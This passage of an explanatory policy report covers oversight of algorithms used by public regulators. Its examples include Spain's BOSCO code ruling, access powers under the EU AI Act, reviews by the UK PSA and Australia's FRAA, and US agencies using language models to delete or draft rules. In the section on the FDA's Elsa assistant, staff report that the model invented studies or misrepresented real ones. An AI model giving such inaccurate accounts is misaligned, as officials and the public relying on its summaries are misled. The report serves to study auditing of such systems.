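The ministry refused to release the code, mainly on the ground of intellectual property, which Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls an excuse. The state also argued that publishing the code would endanger security, because attackers could study it for weaknesses and BOSCO consults government databases of personal information. Lower courts sided with the state, and in November 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Civio's appeal.

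The Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) weighs the public's interest in access against the exceptions in Spain's transparency law and concludes that the state must provide the code. The court described access to public information as a constitutional right that a person can enforce against the administration, not merely a principle to guide officials.

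The judges gave less weight to intellectual property because the state owned BOSCO and used it to perform a public duty, not to compete. They also did not accept that a general risk of attack justified withholding the whole code, because outside scrutiny can reveal weaknesses that the state can then repair. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the judgment a turning point.

The reasoning is convincing for BOSCO, which applies conditions that anyone can read in legislation. It would be less convincing for a program that a private supplier sells to several governments, or for a score used to choose which firms to inspect. In those cases, a court would still have to weigh the interests for and against disclosure, and it might favor secrecy.

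Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* describes the ruling as a precedent for access to other public systems. It is unclear whether the ministry has handed over the code. Even with the code, Civio could not count the people BOSCO had wrongly refused without the applications as well. If the ministry has changed the program during the years of litigation, the current code may not explain why Carmen was refused. An oversight body with its own access rights could have asked for the code and the applications together while the errors were recent.

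### The AI Act's access powers

The European Union's AI Act gives access to official bodies rather than the public, mainly to market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems comply with the Act. For high-risk systems in policing, border management and justice, data-protection authorities or other bodies appointed under the same conditions fill this role. The European Data Protection Supervisor fills it for EU bodies such as Frontex.

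Article 74 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the market surveillance authority full access to the system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, as far as the authority needs them. A regulator that builds its own software can be a provider, because the term covers anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, for use under their own name. The access provision does not mention records of the decisions made with the system, so the authority would have to use its other powers to obtain them.

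The authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request. It must also need the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and checks based on the data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

This order is sensible for most errors. If tests showed that a licensing program treated foreign licences differently, the authority could ask for the code to find out why. But if it waited for a suspicious result, it would never discover the instruction about 29 February, because every test would have passed. It would do better to argue that tests are insufficient whenever a program has too many possible inputs to test them all.

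The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed Article 77, which covers bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality commission. Such a body, if it needs documents about an AI system to do its job, now asks the market surveillance authority, which must provide them "without undue delay" and, where necessary, obtain them from the organisation that supplies or uses the system. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights have been infringed, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

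An intermediary could slow the commission down, particularly as the regulation sets no deadline in days. It could also help a small commission that does not know which company holds the documents. According to the regulation's preamble, such bodies keep any existing power to question an organisation directly, so the change matters most to those with few powers of their own.

The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, while leaving the access powers on the original timetable:

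| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Access powers in Articles 74 and 77 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in deciding who receives public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using when the requirements began to apply |

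The authorities therefore have a right to documents that, in many cases, no one is required to write yet. A benefits agency that already uses a high-risk system may not have to complete its documentation until 2030, unless it significantly changes the system's design after the requirements begin to apply. The EU justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the digital-rights network EDRi, calls the amendments a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply".

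The Act may also leave out some of the software that has caused the most trouble. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a program like BOSCO, which applies conditions that people wrote, may not qualify. Many scores used to choose firms for inspection may also fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. An auditor of public regulators would need access rights that depend on what a program is used to decide, whatever technology it uses.

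### Public and confidential access

Agencies and their suppliers usually resist access on the grounds that it would help people game the system, expose trade secrets, or compromise privacy or security. These can be good reasons not to publish information, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who must keep it confidential.

Gaming means changing what a system measures without changing the behaviour behind it. Suppose a labour inspectorate visits every firm that scores above 60 and adds 25 points if a firm pays many of its wages in cash. A firm with 70 points that learned this could record the cash as expenses, fall to 45 and treat its workers as before. Publishing other rules does no harm. If a firm gains points for filing its safety records late, it can avoid them only by filing on time. Applicants also have little to game in BOSCO, because they can already read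 the conditions in the law. An auditor could examine all of these rules without revealing them to any firm.

A supplier has a legitimate interest in keeping its code from competitors, but less reason to fear a public auditor with a legal duty of secrecy, such as the duty the EU AI Act imposes on market surveillance authorities. The fear is more reasonable if the auditor hires consultants who also sell software, so the auditor should exclude anyone with such a conflict. New York's law protected proprietary information without distinguishing between disclosure to the public and disclosure to the task force. A regulator can avoid the dispute by requiring auditor access in the purchase contract.

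Privacy is mainly a concern with decision records, which may contain people's incomes, illnesses or convictions. The auditor can often work on the regulator's own computers, using records without names. Testing for unequal treatment is harder because it may require information about ethnicity or disability. The 2026 amendments let organisations use such data to detect and correct bias when no other data would work, and the preamble cites tools that assess applications for public permits and licences as an example. But the amendments do not oblige anyone to look for bias, and they forbid other parties to access the data. A regulator relying on them might therefore have to run the test itself while the auditor checked the method and the totals. The auditor would need a separate legal basis to see the individual records.

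Security is a stronger reason to withhold a working copy of a system than to withhold a description of it. This applies even when the auditor is trustworthy, because someone could steal the extra copy. The regulator can reduce the risk by removing passwords from the code and letting the auditor use the system on an isolated computer. It should also have to identify which part is dangerous to disclose, as the two New York academics argued, instead of refusing the whole request.

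A serious drawback of confidential access is that everyone else has to trust the auditor. A public auditor may be too cautious or too busy, or may ask the wrong question. Civio, which found the faults in BOSCO, was not an official auditor. Secrecy can also prevent experts from explaining what they learned, as the Royal Statistical Society feared when Ofqual asked the Society's Fellows to sign a confidentiality agreement.

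Regulators should therefore publish the rules that determine what people are entitled to. They should also publish the code that applies those rules, unless there is a specific reason not to. They can keep personal records and the exact weights of an inspection score confidential, provided an auditor can see them and is free to publish its conclusions. For instance, the labour inspectorate's auditor could report that the rule on cash wages doubles small restaurants' chance of a visit but doesn't uncover more violations, while keeping the rule's 25-point weight confidential.

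## Bodies that already review regulators in health care and finance

An auditor with good access to a system still needs a way to get faulty decisions changed. Two existing bodies review regulators as their main job, but only one examines individual decisions. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the United Kingdom and social workers in England. It checks their final disciplinary decisions and can ask a court to overturn one. Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) reports on how well two financial regulators perform overall, and the law bars it from reviewing individual cases.

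### Yearly reviews of the health regulators

The ten regulators keep registers of about two million doctors, nurses, pharmacists, social workers and other professionals. They set standards for training and conduct, and can restrict or remove someone who is unfit to practise. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) assesses each regulator every year against 18 Standards of Good Regulation, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Its staff collect figures every quarter, audit some case files and look for patterns in what the public tells them. The PSA cannot investigate complaints about a regulator, but it can use the concerns it receives (484 in 2025/26) to decide what to examine.

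In the reviews published that year, the regulators met 89 per cent of the standards on average, and three met them all. Seven failed the standard on how long disciplinary cases take. The median time from a complaint to the final hearing decision was 79 weeks at the regulators of opticians and osteopaths, but 226 weeks at Social Work England.

A regulator that fails a standard faces no automatic penalty, but the PSA can take its concerns to ministers and Parliament, which it has done six times since April 2025. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a July 2026 letter in which the PSA's chair complained about the Health and Care Professions Council, whose register includes paramedics and physiotherapists. The council had not met the standard on delays since 2015/16, and an audit had found avoidable or unexplained delays in about 40 per cent of the cases examined. Complaints are rising across the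 sector, so poor management may not explain all of the delay. But the PSA has reported the same failure for ten years, which suggests that publishing its findings is not enough to fix the problem.

The PSA has also had to ask for a power to require information from regulators. In March 2026 the government proposed one, but only for the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors.

### From a disciplinary panel to court

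The PSA has a stronger remedy for individual decisions. When a regulator receives a serious complaint about a professional, a panel may hold a hearing to decide whether that person is fit to practise. The panel can take no action, issue a warning, impose conditions, suspend the person or remove them from the register. The regulator sends the final decision to the PSA, which can refer it to court under section 29 of a 2002 Act.

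The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) explains in *Appealing fitness to practise decisions* that a panel's decision must be sufficient to protect people's health, safety and wellbeing, maintain public confidence in the profession and uphold professional standards. PSA staff close some cases without a review, mainly those in which the panel removed the person from the register. They read the remaining decisions, ask for the case papers if something looks wrong, and take the most doubtful cases to a meeting where the PSA decides whether to go to court. The PSA needs stronger grounds for going to court than preferring a different sanction, because the panel may have heard the witnesses in person.

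| Stage | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions received | 2,230 | 2,213 |
| Initial reviews | 1,216 | 1,404 |
| Detailed reviews | 70 | 93 |
| Decisions considered at a meeting | 43 | 52 |
| Referrals to court | 21 | 35 |

A case can start in one year and end in the next, so the rows do not all cover the same decisions. In three of the referrals, the PSA joined an appeal by the General Medical Council.

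Of the 24 court cases that concluded in 2025/26, the PSA won or settled 21, lost one and withdrew two. In the previous year it won or settled 26 of 28. Seventeen of those 26 cases ended with a different sanction, including nine removals from the register, and nine went back to the regulator for a new decision. The success rate is high partly because the PSA selects its cases carefully. It may choose not to refer a decision it considers insufficient if its advisers put the chance of winning below 50 per cent. The success rate therefore gives little information about the decisions the PSA did not refer.

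When the PSA has concerns but does not go to court, it sends the regulator "learning points". It sent 253 in 2025/26, and the staff who carry out the yearly reviews look for themes among them. Court cases can also influence later decisions. After the PSA joined an appeal over a doctor who had sexually harassed seven colleagues, the General Medical Council changed its guidance on how to charge and consider such conduct.

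### A referral about two patients

One case that reached the High Court involved two women who did not know each other. The same doctor had treated them on different days in different emergency departments. Both reported that he had spoken in a "hypnotic" manner and asked them to remove their clothes, and one also reported sexual touching.

The panel examined the two accounts separately and found the charges not proved. The PSA argued that the panel had misapplied the law on cross-admissibility, which sets out when evidence about one allegation can support another. If one in 50 false or mistaken complaints included the detail about hypnotic speech, two unrelated complaints of that kind would both include it only one time in 2,500 (50 × 50), so the similarity could make each account more credible. A panel still has to consider other explanations, such as contact between the patients.

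The court agreed that the panel had made a legal error. It quashed the decision and sent the case to a new panel to decide whether the allegations were true. The Professional Standards Authority considers the judgment significant because it sets out what future panels should consider when hearing similar complaints.

A referral does not necessarily protect the public while the court considers it. In December 2025 the High Court refused to keep a different doctor suspended while the PSA appealed against a finding that he was fit to practise, according to Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority update*.

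### Revised standards and statements on AI

In March 2026 the PSA published new standards, which took effect on 1 July and apply to the ten regulators and to 28 voluntary registers for occupations such as counselling. They place more emphasis on governance, on cooperation between organisations, and on checking that professionals remain suitable throughout their careers. The PSA's *Standards for Regulators* (2026) gives examples of the evidence reviewers may consider but does not limit them to a fixed list. Reviewers could therefore ask for test results on a regulator's software without waiting for a new standard. The PSA does not expect to publish its first review under these standards until September 2027.

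The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) has commented more on professionals' use of AI than on regulators' use of it. In evidence to a national commission on AI in health care, the PSA (2026) argued that monitoring of AI health technologies already on the market should be "continuous and agile, rather than episodic". The argument applies equally well to a regulator's own software, although the PSA did not apply it there.

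The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) also runs a group, set up in 2025, in which regulators discuss their own use of AI. In *Let's talk about artificial intelligence and professional regulation*, the PSA's policy director, Melanie Venables, asks whether AI could help clear backlogs of disciplinary cases. She adds that it could reveal or entrench worse outcomes for some groups, and calls this "early-stage work". The PSA does not explain in any of these statements how it would assess a regulator that let software rank or close complaints.

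### Australia's reviewer of financial regulators

The FRAA originated in the Hayne Royal Commission, which investigated misconduct by Australian banks and other financial firms and published its final report in February 2019. *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority Bill 2021* (Zhou, 2021) recounts the commission's criticism of the two main regulators. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices the conduct of companies and financial firms, "rarely went to court" over misconduct, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which tries to prevent banks, insurers and pension funds from failing, never went to court.

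The inquiry also found that parliamentary committees had too little time and expertise to judge such regulators. It recommended a new body to report on each regulator's effectiveness at least every two years, and separate reviews of each regulator's capability at least every four years. In 2021 Parliament gave both tasks to the FRAA.

The *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023) requires ASIC, APRA and their staff to give the FRAA the information and documents it requests and to answer its questions, as far as its work reasonably requires. They cannot withhold a document because it contains confidential legal advice. This gives the FRAA a clearer right of access than the PSA has, but there is no criminal penalty for refusing. Treasury explained in its notes on an earlier draft, *Financial Regulator Assessment Authority Bill 2020* (2020),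 that the FRAA could instead report a regulator's lack of cooperation.

The minister has considerable influence over what the FRAA examines. Nobody can dictate its methods or findings, but the minister can tell it to include or leave out particular matters. The 2020 draft would have let it open extra reviews on its own initiative, as an ombudsman can, but the Act allows them only at the minister's request.

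The Act also prevents the FRAA from "assessing or reporting on only a single case". Treasury said that reviews of particular enforcement actions could threaten the regulators' independence, and that courts, tribunals and the ombudsman already deal with individual complaints. If ASIC wrongly refused a firm a licence, the FRAA could not take up the firm's case, but it could assess whether ASIC's licensing staff had the skills and data to judge applications.

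The FRAA's first report, in August 2022, covered ASIC's planning, surveillance and licensing, and its use of data and technology in each (Ford, 2023, *Industry questions reduced ASIC oversight*). The FRAA found ASIC "generally effective" and made four recommendations (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2022, *FRAA says ASIC ‘generally effective’ but highlights need for ‘cultural shift’*). Later that year, it consulted on its first review of APRA.

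### From two years to five

In May 2023, less than two years after the FRAA began work, the government announced that the FRAA would report every five years instead of every two. The budget papers presented the change as a saving that would help pay for other Treasury work. Parliament passed the change in November 2025, and the FRAA no longer needs any members between reviews.

The Australian Government (2026) argued that less frequent reviews could be more comprehensive and would give ASIC and APRA time to act on the findings. Opposition senators replied in the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* that a regulator could now underperform for five years before anyone raised the alarm. They cited the failures of the First Guardian and Shield investment funds, in which more than 12,000 people lost over $1 billion in retirement savings. The losses show how much harm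 can occur between reviews, but they don't show that an extra review would have prevented it. AFMA, which represents financial-market firms, also rejected the claim that fewer reviews would be more thorough.

The government's point about time is reasonable for changes in a regulator's culture, which may take years to show results, but much weaker for software, which a regulator can alter in an afternoon. The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority must next report on both regulators by 30 June 2028, and a new panel will be appointed before work starts. A report on ASIC delivered at that deadline would come almost six years after the first.

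### Individual outcomes and overall capability

The PSA also examines overall performance in its yearly reviews, so the clearest contrast is between its section 29 work and the FRAA's reports.

| | Case review by the PSA | Capability review by the FRAA |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Final disciplinary decisions | Planning, skills, supervision and use of data |
| When | After each decision, by a legal deadline | Every five years, or when the minister asks |
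| What it can catch | A panel that ignored evidence or chose too weak a sanction | A regulator that lacks the staff or data to find misconduct |
| What it can miss | Complaints closed before a hearing, and sanctions that are too harsh | A wrong decision by an otherwise capable regulator |
| Remedy | A court can quash or replace the decision | Recommendations to the regulator and minister |

Neither kind of review can replace the other. A case reviewer could find every ASIC prosecution sound without learning that ASIC had failed to prosecute hundreds of other firms. A capability reviewer might approve a disciplinary system with well-trained panels and clear guidance without learning that one panel had misapplied the law on evidence.

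### Cost, duplication and pressure

Reviewing regulators costs little compared with regulation itself. The ten health regulators paid the PSA £5.5 million in fees in 2025/26, or about £2.70 for each registered professional. By comparison, a nurse pays £120 a year to stay on the register. The Australian government set aside $7.7 million over three years to establish the FRAA. These sums exclude the time regulators spend answering reviewers' questions.

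Duplication is a more serious objection. ASIC and APRA already answer to ministers and parliamentary committees, and the national audit office and the International Monetary Fund also review them. Treasury replied that the FRAA would add regular expert assessment and could use other bodies' findings instead of repeating their work. But coordination can also cause problems. The PSA delayed a review of the Nursing and Midwifery Council to take account of three other inquiries, then went ahead without all of their results. Its report came out almost three months late, which delayed the start of the next review.

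The PSA may also push panels towards harsher sanctions, because it goes to court only when it thinks a decision does not protect the public enough. In a 2026 case described in Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority* (2026), it argued that removal was the only reasonable sanction for a doctor whom a tribunal had suspended for 12 months. The General Medical Council stayed neutral.

There are some safeguards against excessive harshness. The PSA refers fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, judges apply their own test, and professionals can bring their own appeals and opened 60 in 2025/26. But the PSA's figures cannot show whether panels have become too harsh. In 2024/25 its staff reviewed fewer decisions because more had ended in removal or another outcome that it considers low risk. The PSA believed this reflected better decisions, which may be right, but panels that had become too harsh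 would have produced the same figures.

The FRAA is less likely to influence particular penalties, since it cannot review individual cases or give orders to regulators. Its critics have worried more about whose interests it would serve. Zhou reports that three consumer groups wanted the law to make better consumer outcomes its core concern, so that it would not further the industry's interests instead. Parliament did not adopt their proposal.

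### One fault in thousands of decisions

Suppose a health regulator uses software to clear its backlog by closing complaints that appear trivial. The software closes 6,000 complaints a year, including 300 serious ones whose evidence was in scanned attachments it cannot read. The PSA could not refer any of these cases to court, because no panel made a final decision on them. It might find the fault by auditing the early stages of cases, but it could only report what it found.

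The reviewer should be able to refer the faulty rule itself to court, because extending the power of referral to closed complaints would not be enough. At the 2025/26 rate of 35 referrals a year, the PSA would need more than eight years to take all 300 complaints to court. A ruling on the first might persuade the regulator to reopen the others, but someone would still have to find them. If the reviewer referred the rule, the court could order the regulator to stop using it, identify every complaint it had affected and decide those complaints again.

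Reopening old cases can be unfair to people who were told that the matter was over, but English law allows it in some circumstances. In a case about a pharmacist, the High Court confirmed that public bodies can correct decisions based on a fundamental mistake of fact, and it allowed the regulator to proceed with a case it had wrongly closed. If an error affected many cases, the regulator could start with the complaints that suggest a continuing danger to patients.

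The reviewer would also have to check for both serious complaints wrongly closed and trivial ones needlessly investigated. Suppose the regulator makes its software more cautious, so that it wrongly closes 100 serious complaints instead of 300 but sends 2,000 more trivial ones to investigators. A reviewer who counted only the wrongly closed complaints would see an improvement, but would miss the 2,000 professionals under needless investigation and the delays that the extra work could cause in serious cases. A random sample of closed and investigated complaints would reveal both kinds of error.

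The ban on the FRAA reviewing single cases would probably not stop it from examining a system that had made thousands of decisions. It might have trouble getting access, because the duty to cooperate covers ASIC, APRA and their staff but not the companies that supply their software. The timetable would be a bigger problem. If a fault appeared a month after a review in a system that made 2,000 decisions a year, the system would make almost 10,000 more before the next scheduled report. A major change to the software should therefore trigger a new review, and the reviewer should be able to start one without the minister's permission.

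Automation makes errors easier to correct once someone has found them. The PSA has repeatedly told regulators that panels must apply the guidance on sanctions properly or explain why they depart from it. Yet failures to do so featured in 10 of the 21 appeals it brought in 2024/25, compared with 8 of 30 the year before. Many people sit on these panels, and each has to learn how to use the guidance. A regulator has to correct a program only once, though it should then test the correction. The repairs to Australia's job-seeker system introduced a new error.

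## US agencies using language models to review and write rules

US agencies have used or tested language models to pick rules for repeal, draft new rules and summarise evidence about medicines. A language model writes by choosing one likely word after another and may give different answers to the same question. A regulator that corrects one therefore has less assurance that the correction will hold than it would with a program that follows fixed rules.

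### A tool for deleting housing rules

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a "deregulation decision tool" from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* relays the main figures. DOGE expected the tool to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about 100,000 for deletion. It had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of rules at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks.

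HUD documents published as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) describe how the tool worked. For each section, the software fetched the statutes cited as its legal authority and gave them to a language model with more than 8,000 words of instructions. The model judged whether a statute required the section and applied nine criteria, which included legal questions, such as whether the section went beyond the statute, and policy questions, such as whether its costs to private parties appeared to outweigh the public benefits. The slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory material, which rarely contains evidence of a rule's costs or benefits.

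HUD staff received the results in a spreadsheet and could agree or disagree with each one. Their instructions described the proposed deletions as "the default case". Reviewers had to write three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only one sentence to delete a section that it had kept. The software then drafted the legal documents from the completed spreadsheet.

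A HUD employee told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had wrongly judged a rule to be outside the statute. HUD would not disclose how many rules it was examining, but a spokesperson said the tool would supplement staff judgement rather than replace it, according to The Daily Beast. The White House said only that it was exploring "all options" for cutting rules, E&E News reported in *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

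It is still unclear whether HUD has repealed any regulations based on the tool's output. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that HUD's inventory of AI uses did not list the tool and that HUD did not answer questions about it. The government has since disbanded DOGE, but the Treasury has reported a similar tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Revell's *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026) reports that the government's 2026 regulatory plan targets 702 rules, but that doesn't show that software chose any of them.

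### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation planned to have a model write new rules. In December 2025 it demonstrated Google's Gemini to more than 100 employees, according to ProPublica, which relied on agency records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. He entered a topic and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the rule seemed to be missing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough" at a later meeting, according to notes. He wanted a first draft in 20 minutes and a complete one in 30 days.

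Staff worried about mistakes in rules that keep aircraft flying and stop gas pipelines from exploding. The presenter expected employees to catch the mistakes, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

Officials still expected staff to correct and approve the drafts, so Tech Policy Press went a little beyond the evidence when it argued that the models would make the decisions under this plan. But the first draft has considerable influence, because staff with 30 days to finish will mostly edit it instead of looking for other options.

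One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published. It is unclear whether the department has since issued a rule that Gemini drafted. Its AI plans include software that sorts public comments and detects their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report.

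### The drug regulator's assistant

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave all its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa in June 2025. In its launch announcement, the FDA said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical-trial plans and to identify high-priority inspection targets. The commissioner, Marty Makary, quoted a reviewer as saying they now did two or three days' work in six minutes, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. Another official told RAPS that the model had public data only up to April 2024, so it could have lacked information about newer studies.

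The following month, three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one source as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The FDA's replies were inconsistent. Its head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. But RAPS reported that the agency also said Elsa could not hallucinate, or invent facts. The employees' accounts show that such errors happened but not how often, and models have improved a great deal since then.

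In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can generate documents, search the web and run custom agents. The agency also began connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data. The FDA said human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". An auditor would need to know what this verification involves, because a reviewer who finishes two days' reading in six minutes can't have checked the summary against all its source material.

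By July both Makary and Walsh had left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but outsiders were unsure who was in charge of it, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*. Under an executive order of September 2026, federal agencies now call AI "Super Intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so anyone searching their records needs to use both terms.

### Why a model's work is hard to check

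Suppose a model reviews a rule that makes landlords of subsidised flats test smoke alarms every year. The statute requires "safe" housing but does not mention alarms. In ten runs, the model recommends deleting the rule seven times and keeping it three times. At those rates, two runs would disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The official sees only one run, which might confidently recommend deletion. Unless the original output is on file, an auditor who reruns the model and gets the opposite recommendation can't tell whether somebody altered the first result or the model gave a different answer. If it is on file, the auditor could run the model 100 times to see how close the call had been.

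The wording of the instructions, known as the prompt, can matter even more. The model might recommend deleting a smoke-alarm testing rule every time if asked whether the statute expressly requires the tests, but always keep the rule if asked whether they are a reasonable way to keep housing safe. An auditor would therefore need to see HUD's prompt. The government removed it from the released documents under a freedom-of-information exemption that protects internal deliberations, but that exemption does not limit an official auditor's access.

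The underlying model can also change. Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude until 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The FDA switched to Gemini, so testing the current Elsa would reveal little about a summary that Claude wrote in January. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, warned that the agency would have to rebuild and retest the way Elsa finds and summarises documents. They added that the file on a single drug application might contain inconsistent analyses by two models, which could give someone grounds to challenge the decision in court.

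An official's signature does not show how long the official spent checking a document. HUD used several people to review its 1,083 sections, but it has not said how many or how long they spent. One person working ten eight-hour days would have had less than four and a half minutes for each section. DOGE estimated in its slides that AI would cut the time lawyers needed to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments from ten hours to 12 minutes. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that in practice such reviews often took weeks.

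### Records for reconstructing one decision

To find out how an agency decided to delete the smoke-alarm rule, an auditor would need these records:

| Record | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model name, version, settings and date of use | Whether the model changed between this decision and similar ones |
| The full prompt, including instructions that staff cannot see | Whether the wording favoured deletion |
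| Copies of every document the model received or retrieved | Whether it had the current statute and the evidence on fires |
| Every output, including discarded ones | Whether someone reran the model until it gave the preferred answer |
| Edits and approvals, with names and times | Who checked the recommendation, and how much time they had |
| The official's own reasons | Whether a person considered the arguments for keeping the rule |
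| Test results from before use and after each change | How often the agency knew the model made mistakes |

The software should save most of this automatically, because staff will not remember months later which of several answers they used. Web searches need particular care, since a page Elsa retrieved in May might have changed by December. The agency's contract should also require the supplier to announce model changes and keep old versions available for testing. If old versions become unavailable, as when a president bans a supplier overnight, the saved outputs may be the only evidence left.

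These records would contain drug companies' trade secrets and officials' candid advice, so an auditor would have to see some of them in confidence.

### Public comments and the courts

A US agency that wants to adopt or repeal a rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. This gives outsiders a chance to catch a model's mistakes. A tenants' group, for example, could point out that the agency had ignored evidence on fire deaths. But HUD's reviewers could recommend faster procedures, including one in which the change takes effect on publication and people comment afterwards.

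Agencies are also using AI to read public comments. SEJ reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. If an engineer supported a new rule on lorry brakes but warned that it underestimated stopping distances on wet roads, the tool could correctly label her a supporter and the agency could still miss her warning.

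Sorting comments is not new. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and arrange them by subject, according to GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). He thought software did this quickly and rather effectively. Using it this way is reasonable if someone then reads the substantive comments. An essay in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a hypothetical case in which HUD uses AI to draft a repeal, analyse the comments and answer them. The public might find the process more responsive than usual because more people would get individual replies, but those replies would not show that an official had reconsidered anything.

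People harmed by a rule can challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to reason from the evidence to a decision. Lauren McFerran, of a trade-union technology institute, told a panel that this reasoning could be hard to review if nobody knew how a model had reached its result. An agency could fairly reply that judges already review rules written by people by examining the published reasons and the evidence in the agency's record. If those are sound, the drafting method may not matter. But a model can write plausible reasons for a choice that an official never really considered, and the record may not reveal this unless it includes the prompt and the earlier outputs.

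In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether individual humanities grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion. The government then cancelled grants worth more than $100 million. In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026).

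The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, the Free Speech Center reports. McMahon rejected this argument and found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense, according to the Miami Herald. The ruling concerned grants and constitutional rights, so it does not settle how closely officials must check a rule drafted by AI, but it does make it harder for any agency to blame the software. The details emerged only because people sued after losing their grants.

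### White House rules and their deadlines

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for agencies' use of AI in an April 2025 memorandum. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to document that they were doing so. They must stop using any system that does not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Another memorandum, on political neutrality in language models, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and start asking suppliers for basic documentation.

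These requirements are useful, but each agency largely decides which of its systems are high-impact. HUD could argue that a lawyer's approval, not the tool's recommendation, was the principal basis for a repeal. The National Law Review describes the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory, where the use presumed to be high-impact was a tool for searching surveillance video. The agency did not put its AI for public comments or pesticide registration in that category. This may be correct if staff do the real analysis, but an outsider cannot tell from an inventory whether they do.

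The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews important draft rules before publication. A 2025 executive order extended this review to regulators that Congress set up as independent, as OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains. The reviewers could ask how an agency used AI, but they have little time to do so when a rule is up for repeal. In October 2025 a White House memorandum set a presumptive limit of 28 days for reviewing deregulatory actions that need a factual record, and 14 days for repealing rules that are unlawful on their face, according to the National Law Review. The memorandum also describes the office as a "partner in the deregulation agenda", so the office is not an independent check on software built to serve that agenda.

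### Audits and the removal of inspectors general

Neither GAO nor an inspector general appears to have published an audit of the accuracy of HUD's tool, the transport department's drafting or Elsa's summaries. The closest is GAO's *Strategic Plan*, a November 2026 report on the FDA's plan for modernising its computer systems. GAO considers the plan robust but capable of improvement. Elsa's summaries could cite studies that don't exist even if the plan is good, so someone would still have to compare a sample of them with the original documents.

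Inspectors general have the access needed to audit how agencies use language models. But on 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those for HUD, the transport department and the health department, which includes the FDA. The law allows a president to remove inspectors general, but Trump did not give Congress the required 30 days' notice with detailed reasons.

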